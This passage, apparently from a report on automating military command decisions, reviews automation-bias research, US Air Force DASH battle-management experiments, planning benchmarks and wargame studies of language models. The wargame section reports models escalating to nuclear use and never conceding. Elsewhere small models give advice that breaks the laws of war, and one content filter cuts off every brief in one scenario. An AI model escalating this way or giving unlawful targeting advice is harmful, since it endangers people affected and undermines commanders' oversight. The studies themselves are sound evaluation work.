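Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Most of the correlations in those four experiments were zero.

Jamieson and Skraaning then published a test with professionals, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), in which eight licensed nuclear crews worked through operating procedures in a full simulator, by hand and with three degrees of computer support. During each scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice and close another valve behind it. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to what the lumberjack effect predicts, and the degree of automation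 accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in awareness scores. It had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the valve.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, discuss this experiment alongside three others from nuclear simulators. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient with no measurable loss of awareness or of performance after a fault, although the participants were mostly engineers working alone. In another, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators kept track of events even though the researchers had expected them not to.

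Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the experiment with the eight crews:

- The valve failed, but the procedure software never did.
- The awareness test asked operators afterwards which readings had been important, and knowing that a valve matters is different from knowing that it is open.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so there was nothing to trade off.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real loss.
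- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying in touch with the process as automation increased.

Jamieson and Skraaning reported that the degree of automation accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in operators' ratings of how far they had fallen out of touch, and 41 per cent of the variation in their ratings of cooperation with the machine.

A reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), stood by the sceptical conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis ample statistical power, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. This largely answers the complaint about numbers. The complaint about what failed is harder to dismiss and matters most for command.

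The nuclear experiments are fairly good evidence that trained crews using heavily automated procedures can deal with unexpected problems in the world, such as a stuck valve or, in the military case, a cratered runway, while the software is still working. They are poor evidence about how crews would cope with an error in the software itself, such as marking the crater on the wrong runway. Every crew also met a stuck valve in all four of its scenarios, so it was unlikely to be surprised after the first one, whereas a headquarters might use a planning tool for months before the tool made its first serious error.

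Research on everyday drivers is also inconclusive. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found that earlier studies disagreed on whether drivers' workload with partial automation stays close to that of manual driving and on how much drivers look away from the road.

### An assistant in the command post

Experiments with officers at command displays are rare and small. For the University of Kansas dissertation *The Impact of Automated Cognitive Assistants on Situational Awareness*, Fischer studied 12 officers using Command Post of the Future, a shared display that the US Army introduced in 2004. The officers formed two teams, each acting as a brigade's staff. Each team did one trial with the display alone and one with an added assistant, from DARPA's Personalized Assistant that Learns programme, that helped them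 manage tasks and information.

Results were better with the assistant on every comparison, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Officers rated their own situation awareness at 1.85 with the assistant and 2.06 without it, on a scale where lower is better (p = 0.057). On quizzes about the situation, they averaged 67 with it and 59 without it. With the assistant, they submitted their work in about nine minutes instead of ten, and its quality score was 2.89 instead of 2.53. Officers rated the software's support for their decisions significantly higher in the second trial than in the first, whichever version they were using.

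These results come from only 12 people, so the assistant may have helped or made no difference. The results do not conflict with the lumberjack effect, because the assistant mainly gathered and organised information, and the meta-analysis suggests that automating this kind of work harms performance little when the automation fails. Fischer's comparison also did not test what the officers would do if the assistant misled them, which a buyer would need to know.

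### The objection to fixed levels

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, wanted to drop levels. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), it objected that levels focus designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and person work together, and imply that a system can stay at one level for a whole mission. The board advised designers to ask instead which decisions to delegate to the machine, for whom, and when in the mission.

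Airlines had come to a similar view through experience. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had written rigid levels of automation into their policies and then abandoned them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the route computer on and off independently, and the combinations do not fall into a single order from least to most automated. Jamieson and Skraaning had the same difficulty when they tried to rank six realistic scenarios from a 1998 simulator study by how automated they were. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on whether they counted the automatic devices or timed them, and on how they treated manual work.

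*What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers fixing its type and level in advance. Designers can instead let the degree of automation change with the situation, but operators then have to keep track of who is doing what. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the older concepts and argues that the trade-off model can still help designers if they simplify some parts and elaborate others.

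The board was right to object to rating whole systems. Calling Maven "level 4" would mean very little, since an officer can use it to look at a map or to order a strike. The objection applies less to the four stages when designers use them as a checklist for one task under stated conditions. A company that advertises "decision support" then has to say whether its product also discards options, and who can see them.

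### What approval, veto and delegation demand

At the choosing and acting stages, most of the argument is about three arrangements. They ask for different kinds of work at different times.

| | Approval before action | Veto | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's work | Understand each proposal well enough to refuse it | Keep watch, and find the bad action before time runs out | Set limits beforehand that fit situations nobody has seen yet, and check the results |
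| If the person is busy | Nothing happens | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| If the link fails | Nothing happens | The action goes ahead, unless designers make the software stop | The action goes ahead within its limits |
| Likely failure | Consent without a look, or a lost opportunity | A bad action that nobody caught in time | Limits that do not fit the case |

Approval has the safest default, but an officer can approve without thinking. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, start from the premise that pressing a button at a computer's prompt, without understanding, is not acceptable as meaningful human control. They describe an older practice that could serve as a model, the back briefing, in which subordinates explain to the commander in detail how they intend to carry out an order and the commander questions the plan.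 Software that presented its route, timing and risks in this way would give an officer something specific to refuse. Experiments on automation bias suggest that an officer shown only a score and a green button will probably press the button.

Whether a veto keeps most of that control while saving time depends on how long the officer has to object. The second drone in the first section leaves for the river crossing in 60 seconds unless somebody objects. If the officer needs 15 seconds to notice the message, 40 to open the video and compare it with the map, and 10 to decide and press the key, the whole check takes 65 seconds. The drone would leave five seconds before even a competent and attentive officer could finish. The officer could still cancel on reflex, without checking, but the software is of no use to a staff that cancels everything.

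Lengthening the window to 90 seconds solves the problem for one message. If two arrive together, the officer finishes with the first after 65 seconds and the second after 115, so the second drone has already left. The screen still shows a veto button and the manual describes a human on the loop, but the force has fully delegated the decision on the second message in each pair. Designers therefore have to compare the window with the time an officer needs to find a reason to refuse during the busiest hour they expect, not during a quiet demonstration.

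When a person must approve each action, the same overload produces a queue. That is the better result when the decisions can wait, but it can be disastrous when they can't. Air defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. In such cases, full delegation also makes it clear that nobody will check the individual shot. This gives the commander a reason to set tight limits on area, duration and type of target, which may be set too loosely if the commander is relying on a veto that nobody can use.

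### Setting the degrees: a damaged base and a strike

Suppose missiles crater the runway of an air base while 14 of its aircraft are in the air. Field A is 12 minutes away, and field B is 18 minutes away in the opposite direction. One aircraft has fuel for 25 minutes and must keep five in reserve, so it can fly for 20.

If the aircraft waits overhead for instructions, it can no longer reach B after two minutes, or A after eight. If it sets off for A straight away, the order can be reversed for only one minute, because each minute flown towards A adds another to the flight back to B. (After t minutes it has 20 − t minutes of fuel left and needs 18 + t to reach B, so t cannot exceed 1.) A second aircraft, with fuel for 60 minutes, can set off for A and still turn round for B at any point before it lands.

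The task and the software are the same for both, but the sensible degree of automation differs. An officer who needs two minutes for each diversion can approve four in the eight minutes available. If five aircraft are as short of fuel as the first, the fifth gets its answer after ten minutes, too late to reach either field. For those five, the software should choose and send the diversion at once. A veto from the ground would be almost useless because the diversion can be reversed for only one minute, but the crew can refuse the order, and the pilot has a fuel gauge that does not depend on the software. For the other nine, a person has time to approve the plan as a whole, and this is worth doing because where the armed aircraft land tonight determines what the force can do tomorrow.

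The strike is the one on the four vehicles near the river crossing, which the software has labelled as probable rocket launchers. The two tasks might be set up like this:

| Stage | Diverting the aircraft | Approving the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Automatic: fuel, weather, state of runways and parking space | Automatic search of video and radar; an officer can send a sensor for another look |
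| Analysing | Automatic, with the fuel sums on display | Software labels the vehicles and shows what counts against the label; an officer confirms it from a separate source |
| Choosing | Automatic for aircraft short of fuel; approval of the whole plan for the rest | An officer decides whether to strike; software lists the weapons that could do it and the likely damage nearby |
| Acting | Automatic message to the crew, who can refuse | Release only after approval; automatic guidance afterwards |

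Gathering looks much the same in both columns. The differences start at analysis, mostly because some results are easier to check than others. An officer can verify a fuel calculation in seconds, and a pilot can confirm it. The label "rocket launcher" is harder to check, because an officer who looks at the same video has no more information than the software had, and both may mistake a timber lorry under a tarpaulin for a launcher. A useful check needs a second source, such as radio intercepts or a patrol that can see the road, which takes longer to get.

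The columns differ at the last two stages in how easily an action can be reversed. Most diversions can be changed for a while, and an aircraft that lands at the wrong field can usually fly on the next day. A crew may be able to steer some weapons away in the last seconds of flight, but the impact can't be reversed. In the strike, attacking by mistake is also normally worse than holding fire by mistake. If the force attacks and the vehicles are lorries, it kills their drivers. If it holds fire and launchers drive away, it has normally lost an opportunity that may come again.

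There is some evidence that leaving weapon release to a person does little to reduce performance. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control and full automation with partial automation, in which the computer located and identified the target and the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper recommends leaving release with the pilot on grounds of performance alone. Because the study concerned pilots in a cockpit, its findings apply only loosely to an officer working through a queue of targets.

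Time pressure is the reason people most often give for automating a strike, but it is weaker here than it sounds. The vehicles might leave in ten minutes, whereas the aircraft short of fuel faces certain loss. The case changes if the launchers are about to fire on a column at the crossing, since waiting could then kill as many people as a mistake would, but the label is still no easier to verify. A commander who expects such cases would do better to put a second sensor over the crossing in advance, cutting the check from ten minutes to one, than to replace approval with a sixty-second veto.

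## Testing the quality of machine-made plans

Letting software divert aircraft by itself, or approving its whole plan for nine aircraft at once, makes sense only if its plans are usually sound. Much of the public evidence comes from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments. In the most striking result, 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, compared with 48% of the human crews'.

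### The 2025 experiments

Each DASH event lasts two weeks and takes place in Las Vegas. In 2025 several companies and a team of military programmers wrote tools for functions in the Transformational Model, the Air Force's list of command decisions, working on one function at a time. Developers worked alongside air battle managers and revised the code as they received comments from them. The organisers then used a simulated war to compare work done with and without the software.

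The first round, in April 2025, covered "perceive actionable entity", or working out what can and should be done about something on the map. Four companies and the military team worked with US and Canadian battle managers. The crews went through one scenario with their existing tools, then similar ones with the prototypes. According to Henley, who writes for an Air Force public affairs office, decisions took a seventh as long on average with the prototypes. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid answers, with about the same error rate. The crews always used their existing tools first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

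In the July round, six companies and the military team matched effectors to targets. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the crews produced three in 16 minutes. Not all ten were usable. He gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target in cloudy weather, when such a sensor may not see it. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

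The published figures for this round are inconsistent. Sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as eight seconds, but in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, described the software as sixteen times faster, and a battle manager said the manual process took about ten minutes. Ten options against three is also far from the official claim of a thirtyfold increase. These figures probably measure different things, such as the time the software needs to calculate and the time a crew needs to decide. The distinction matters to a buyer because if a crew spends four minutes checking what the software produced in eight seconds, the whole decision is just under four times faster than before, which is useful but much less than 120 times.

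In September the task was to generate battle courses of action, for example by adding tankers, jammers and sensors to a bomber's attack. Seven teams worked with US, Canadian and British operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

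Ohlund said the team had observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output presented as sound. The developers had designed the tools to avoid them, and the organisers had watched for them. But the simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The tools therefore had fewer chances to repeat July's mistake with the infrared weapon. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator who had arrived sceptical, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

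### The 2026 rounds

The May 2026 test, named MASH by adding "multi" to the earlier name, chained together tools for all three functions. Six companies and the military programmers again supplied the tools, and members of the Space Force joined the crews. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier. With the tool, the team completed five or six in the same time.

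That account comes from one team, which also had a week's practice. Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the Air Force Research Laboratory, saw a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans in the second week, which she credited to collaboration between crews and developers. The analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop reported on MASH, and Ohlund gave only "initial trends", which pointed to faster decisions and more viable options.

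Another DASH run followed in July, with a Space Force member leading the crew. The tools recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. Henley's report, released in September, describes software that measured each run as it happened, so that companies and operators could immediately see what a tool had changed. It says that teaming people with machines can significantly speed up decisions, but gives no figures for speed or validity. The 97% from 2025 therefore remains the main figure for plan quality in the official accounts.

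### What 97% against 48% shows

Ohlund acknowledged the limits of the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training and put them under pressure with a one-hour limit. Besides dealing with airstrikes and aircraft whose home base was damaged, the crews had to investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment also used unclassified approximations of the classified networks and data the crews were used to.

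People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. People forgot or misremembered parts of it, whereas the best tools retained everything. That is an advantage in war, which produces unfamiliar problems. But the company behind the 97% had first "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this as reports arrived, and the "under a minute" figure does not include that time.

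The comparison also sets the best tool against typical crews. The best of several scores tends to overstate a tool's quality, even when the tools are equally good. Suppose seven tools each produce a valid plan 80% of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores will average close to 90% by luck alone. Luck cannot explain a gap of 49 points, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to score somewhat less than 97% next time. A better comparison would be the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

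A plan is valid if it could work and breaks no tactical rule, so ten valid plans for escorting a convoy may include several that no experienced officer would choose. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 battle management functions, and a chain of tools is less reliable than any single tool in it. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

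The third round does show that software can combine a large amount of unfamiliar but well-prepared data much faster than a stressed crew, and with fewer mistakes. The crews' poor results also raise doubts about how much their approval is worth on the same problems. A crew that produces valid plans only 48% of the time on a given kind of problem may not be good at spotting the machine's invalid ones either. Checking a plan is often easier than making one, but an officer who has never worked with jammers may not notice that the plan uses the wrong jammer.

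### What a fair test would need

A fair test would include familiar problems as well as unfamiliar ones, and let crews use their normal equipment for both. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in the second round, told DefenseScoop that existing training did not cover how to make full use of other services' systems. If crews matched the software on ordinary air problems, part of the 49-point gap would be due to a lack of training, and a course in electronic warfare might close some of it for less money.

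The data should also get worse during the test, as they would in a war. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to do this. The researchers built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, disguised the names and places, and had nine language models recommend what to do. They then removed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the tactical information in turn to measure how quickly the decisions got worse. Performance fell drastically when information was missing, and also when the researchers compressed the models by storing their internal numbers at lower precision, a common way to fit a model onto small hardware. This matters for the argument that software on board an aircraft can take over when communications fail, because the model on the aircraft may be a smaller or compressed version of the one that passed the test at headquarters. Recommendations from small models designed for such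 hardware broke the laws of war in up to nearly 70% of cases, while those from the leading commercial models mostly complied.

Deception needs a separate test because false data, unlike missing data, leave no visible gap. Li and colleagues inserted conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. An air force could run the same scenario twice, the second time with a false report that a bridge is down, and compare the plans. A good tool would show which report its plan depends on and how the plan would change if that report were wrong. In war, information about the enemy will not arrive in a tidy, standard format, and once the enemy knows how a tool weighs its sources, it will design decoys to exploit that.

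Scoring should be independent of the people who build the tools. At MASH, the operators acted as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This is a sensible way to improve software, but it makes the grades unreliable because the graders have helped to make what they are grading and the developers have seen the kind of problem to expect. The final problems should be new to everyone, and the judges should not know whether a plan came from a crew or a program.

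Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, offer the most developed method of scoring so far. Most of them work at Scale AI, an AI company. Their benchmark tests mission analysis, the early step of planning in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a course of action. Each of ten invented crises comes with ten to twelve staff documents, some of them contradictory. Military planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements in advance and gave each a weight: 9 if missing it breaks the analysis, 5 if it is important and 2 if it is a useful nuance. Specific wrong moves, such as treating an uncertain attribution as a confirmed fact, cost 5 or 9 points. The score is

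S = (weights of requirements met − weights of wrong moves made) / (weights of all requirements)

Suppose a brief has to meet four requirements, one worth 9 points, one worth 5 and two worth 2 each, for a total of 18. A brief that misses only the 9-point requirement scores 9/18, or 0.5. If it also makes a wrong move with a 9-point penalty, it scores 0, although it met three of the four requirements.

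The researchers used a language model to grade the plans, after checking it against four qualified planners. The planners agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Adding the model as a fifth judge barely changed the score, to 0.41. If qualified planners differ this much over single pass-or-fail items, they may well differ over whether a whole plan is "viable and tactically valid". Reports of a validity figure should therefore include the number of judges and how far they agreed.

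Of the twenty models tested, the best got 62% of the items right. Pooled across the main comparison, models met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright but only 33% of those that a planner had to infer. They did particularly badly at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding (31%) and at anticipating decision points (38%). About 60% of the failures were omissions. A headquarters would also want to know before a crisis whether a model's content filter could interrupt its work. Claude Fable 5.1's filter cut off every brief in one scenario and most of those in another.

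These results are compatible with the 97%. The Air Force's judges assessed whether the plans would work, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured how much of a complete analysis was present, and a workable plan can still overlook something important. They also tested general models with a single prompt, not tools built for the task. Without scores for human staffs, nobody can say whether 62% is better or worse than a headquarters would manage. But omissions are the hardest faults for a reviewer to catch, because there is no wrong statement to object to.

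A fair test also has to compare the team of person and machine with each of them alone. The 2025 rounds made parts of this comparison, but the headline figures for the third pit people against software. The missing figure is the share of valid plans after a crew has reviewed the software's output. Suppose a share p of the machine's plans is valid, reviewers repair a share c of the bad ones, and they spoil a share d of the good ones by changing or rejecting them. Review then raises the share of valid plans only if

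(1 − p)·c > p·d

If reviewers correct 50% of invalid plans (c) and spoil 5% of valid ones (d), review helps as long as fewer than about 91% of the machine's plans are valid. It would raise a tool's share of valid plans from 70% to about 82%, but would lower a share of 97% to about 94%. These values of c and d are invented, but any force can measure its own by planting known faults in some of the plans. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. Review may still be worthwhile if it spoils a few routine plans but prevents a strike on a hospital.

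### When more options make judging harder

In the second DASH round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need more than 50 hours to look at one tool's output.

There is a good argument for software that offers commanders a wide range of options. Mucheberger said that a request for sensors brought a particular reconnaissance aircraft to mind, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Software can widen the choice by suggesting the satellite. Ohlund makes a similar argument about bombers, which can approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft, so that commanders can keep some options open as events develop. This argument supports options that differ from one another, which a tool can fail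 to provide even when it produces 300 plans, because they may all be variations on a single idea.

The number of options creates two further difficulties. Comparing every plan with every other means considering n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which soon becomes impossible. In practice the reviewer relies on the software's ranking, which becomes less trustworthy as the list grows. If every plan has the same true chance of success, 0.60, and the software's estimates are off by a random amount, typically about 0.10 in either direction, the top-ranked plan is the one with the largest error in its favour.

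| Options | Pairs to compare | Estimated success of the top plan, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 0.89 |

When all the plans are equally good, an officer who sees one with an estimated 89% chance of success cannot tell that it is no better than the rest. When the plans differ in quality, searching more of them finds better ones, but the top estimate is still too high on average. Errors that all the plans share are worse, because a long list of plans then reassures the officer but gives no protection against those errors. For example, if the software has missed the cloud over the target, it may offer dozens of attacks with infrared weapons.

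A tool can reduce the officer's burden by dropping any plan that another beats on every measure, grouping near-copies, and showing three or four plans that rest on different assumptions. Testers should therefore score the list the officer sees rather than the number of plans produced in an hour.

### Language models in simulated crises

None of these tests measures how the enemy would respond, so a plan can be valid, complete and well ranked and still turn a border incident into a war. Researchers have studied this danger by having language models play the role of national leaders.

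Later work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, one model played all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions over 14 days, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All of them escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, though peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones and nuclear attacks were rare. Those models are long obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 later models.

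Some researchers think the alarm is premature. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model and changed two things any user can change. Reducing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Instructing the model, in fewer than 50 words, to think privately about ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57%, and nuclear actions disappeared. Telling it instead to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by only 28%.

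This result is encouraging, but the experiment did not measure whether the simulated nations still achieved their aims, and a nation that always backed down would score very well. The result also means that whoever writes a tool's standing instructions influences how aggressive its advice is, and the officer who reads the plan may never see those instructions. A buyer can learn little about the configured product from a test of the bare model, and a product that has passed needs to be tested again after someone edits its prompt.

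More recent models still escalate when they face an opponent over many moves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in at least 64% of its games, and one did so in 86%. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever did, even when losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

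Models are much less aggressive when they answer single questions than when they play a whole game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, put 151 scenarios to eight models in thousands of variations and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though some threatened to use them in more than a fifth of their answers. Part of the difference from Payne's results arises because Payne counted games and the benchmark counted answers. But even a 2% chance on each turn would produce nuclear use in only about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's. The rest presumably comes from differences between the models and the options they were given, and from the pressure of facing an opponent who retaliates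 in a game that one side must lose. A planning tool that advises a headquarters day after day is used in conditions closer to Payne's games, so a reassuring score on single questions is weak evidence of how it would behave.

Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model gave a nuclear answer on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in these scenarios but also recommended nuclear use most often. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and the researchers do not call it bias because these questions have no agreed right answer.

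These findings concern models making decisions for a country, so they apply only loosely to a program that matches jammers to targets. They apply more directly to tools that use a language model to draft courses of action or predict the enemy's reply. Testers could give such a tool the same problem twenty times and count how often its first choice changes from waiting to attacking. They could repeat the problem with an hour to decide and then with five minutes, since the tool is bought for speed and deadlines may change its advice. They could also check whether it ever suggests holding, withdrawing or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. If a tool offers only ways to attack, the officer using it would have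 to think of such alternatives without its help.

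## Predicting when people will accept wrong advice or reject right advice

A flawed plan does less harm if the officer approving it notices the flaw. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often people notice such flaws, mostly with students, pilots and doctors, and only recently with military cadets. From their results, one can roughly estimate how many bad recommendations a staff will miss, but the estimate depends on conditions that a headquarters may not meet.

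### When an aid is usually right

Much of this work starts from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students worked on a simple flight simulator, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressing a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and which button to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid, unlike the gauges, was sometimes wrong. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

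Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although gauges on the same screen contradicted those instructions.

It is much easier to find cases afterwards where an officer followed wrong advice than cases where an officer missed something the software did not flag. The log shows the wrong recommendation and the officer's approval, but it has no record of a tank that the software never marked and that nobody therefore looked for.

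The aid still improved the students' results overall. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on this and several later experiments, Skitka gives average scores of about 89 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 84 without it. But the aid alone was right 88 times, and having a person supervise it added less than one correct response in a hundred, even though students who simply read the gauges caught nearly every event that it missed.

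BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar case in medicine. In an experiment where 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans, AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. An armed force therefore can't conclude from better average results that its officers are still checking the software's advice.

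### Why people stop checking

Checking a computer's advice takes effort every time and usually finds nothing wrong, so people skip it. Aviation Today gives two further explanations, both social. People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, and they may treat a computer as another member of the group. They may also regard it as an authority that knows more than they do.

There is some direct evidence that people hand over responsibility to an aid. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and miss more unannounced events (0.44). But only 39 students answered, and they did so after the task, when some may have been trying to explain what they had done.

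The students in this experiment relied on the aid too much, even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. This result does not fit well with the idea that people overrate the machine.

Skitka then tested whether people who follow wrong advice look at the evidence against it and discount it, or never look. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Each question stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average the students had no preference for the computer, and they mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that people follow wrong advice mainly because they never look at the evidence against it. However, the students did not have to fly an aircraft while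 answering, and each question gave them both readings.

Professional pilots also accept wrong advice. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots in a simulator experiment shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indications of a fire. Afterwards the pilots said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. An officer's sincere account of having checked a target is therefore weak evidence that the check took place.

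Vigilance also fades when errors are rare. If one recommendation in five is wrong, an officer who checks ten will probably find a fault. If one in 200 is wrong, the same officer may check for days and find none, and every clean result makes the next check seem less worthwhile. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes an experiment that deliberately encouraged this loss of vigilance. Participants received several rounds of perfect advice on controlling an industrial process, and then either lost the aid or received wrong advice from it. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. This supports the earlier doubt about the lumberjack experiments, in which the machine merely stopped.

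*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even when people had only one task, though specialists had thought it arose only when people had several things to do at once. In single tasks, it typically occurred when people were diagnosing a problem and the advice was hard to verify. Judging a course of action is a task of this kind. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, so the evidence is patchy. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a later experiment on drug prescriptions, found both kinds of error but no effect from making the task more complex or interrupting it.

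The same review found that people made more over-reliance errors with a steadily accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, take this to mean that higher accuracy leads to more bias. The comparison supports a slightly narrower claim, that people check less when nothing reminds them that the aid can fail. A more accurate aid is usually still worth having. If an aid is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers miss 20% of its errors, 2 bad recommendations in every 100 get through. If its error rate falls to 2% and reviewers relax so much that they miss 60% of its errors, 1.2 in every 100 get through. The improvement lets more errors through only if the share that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

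A commander should worry more about where the remaining errors occur. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that automation bias is particularly pronounced in ambiguous and rare cases, which are also the cases good software is most likely to get wrong. It also describes a trial in which doctors worked through difficult eye cases with a conversational AI. Their confidence rose even when the AI had led them to abandon a correct answer.

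### Who relies on the machine most

Most of these experiments used small groups in one country, but Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. In most of these ten rounds, they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

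Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's background in AI, a combined measure of their knowledge, familiarity and experience using it. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. That chance peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

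The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for using it to choose staff is limited. The fall near the top of the scale is based on the few people who scored there. The main measure also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a person who switches often may be gullible or may be making sensible use of help.

People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round right switched their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The most persuasive adviser overall was a human analyst with "extensive testing and training", which is evidence against the idea that people always defer to machines. But when the adviser was still in training, people followed the AI more readily than the human.

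### West Point cadets and civilians

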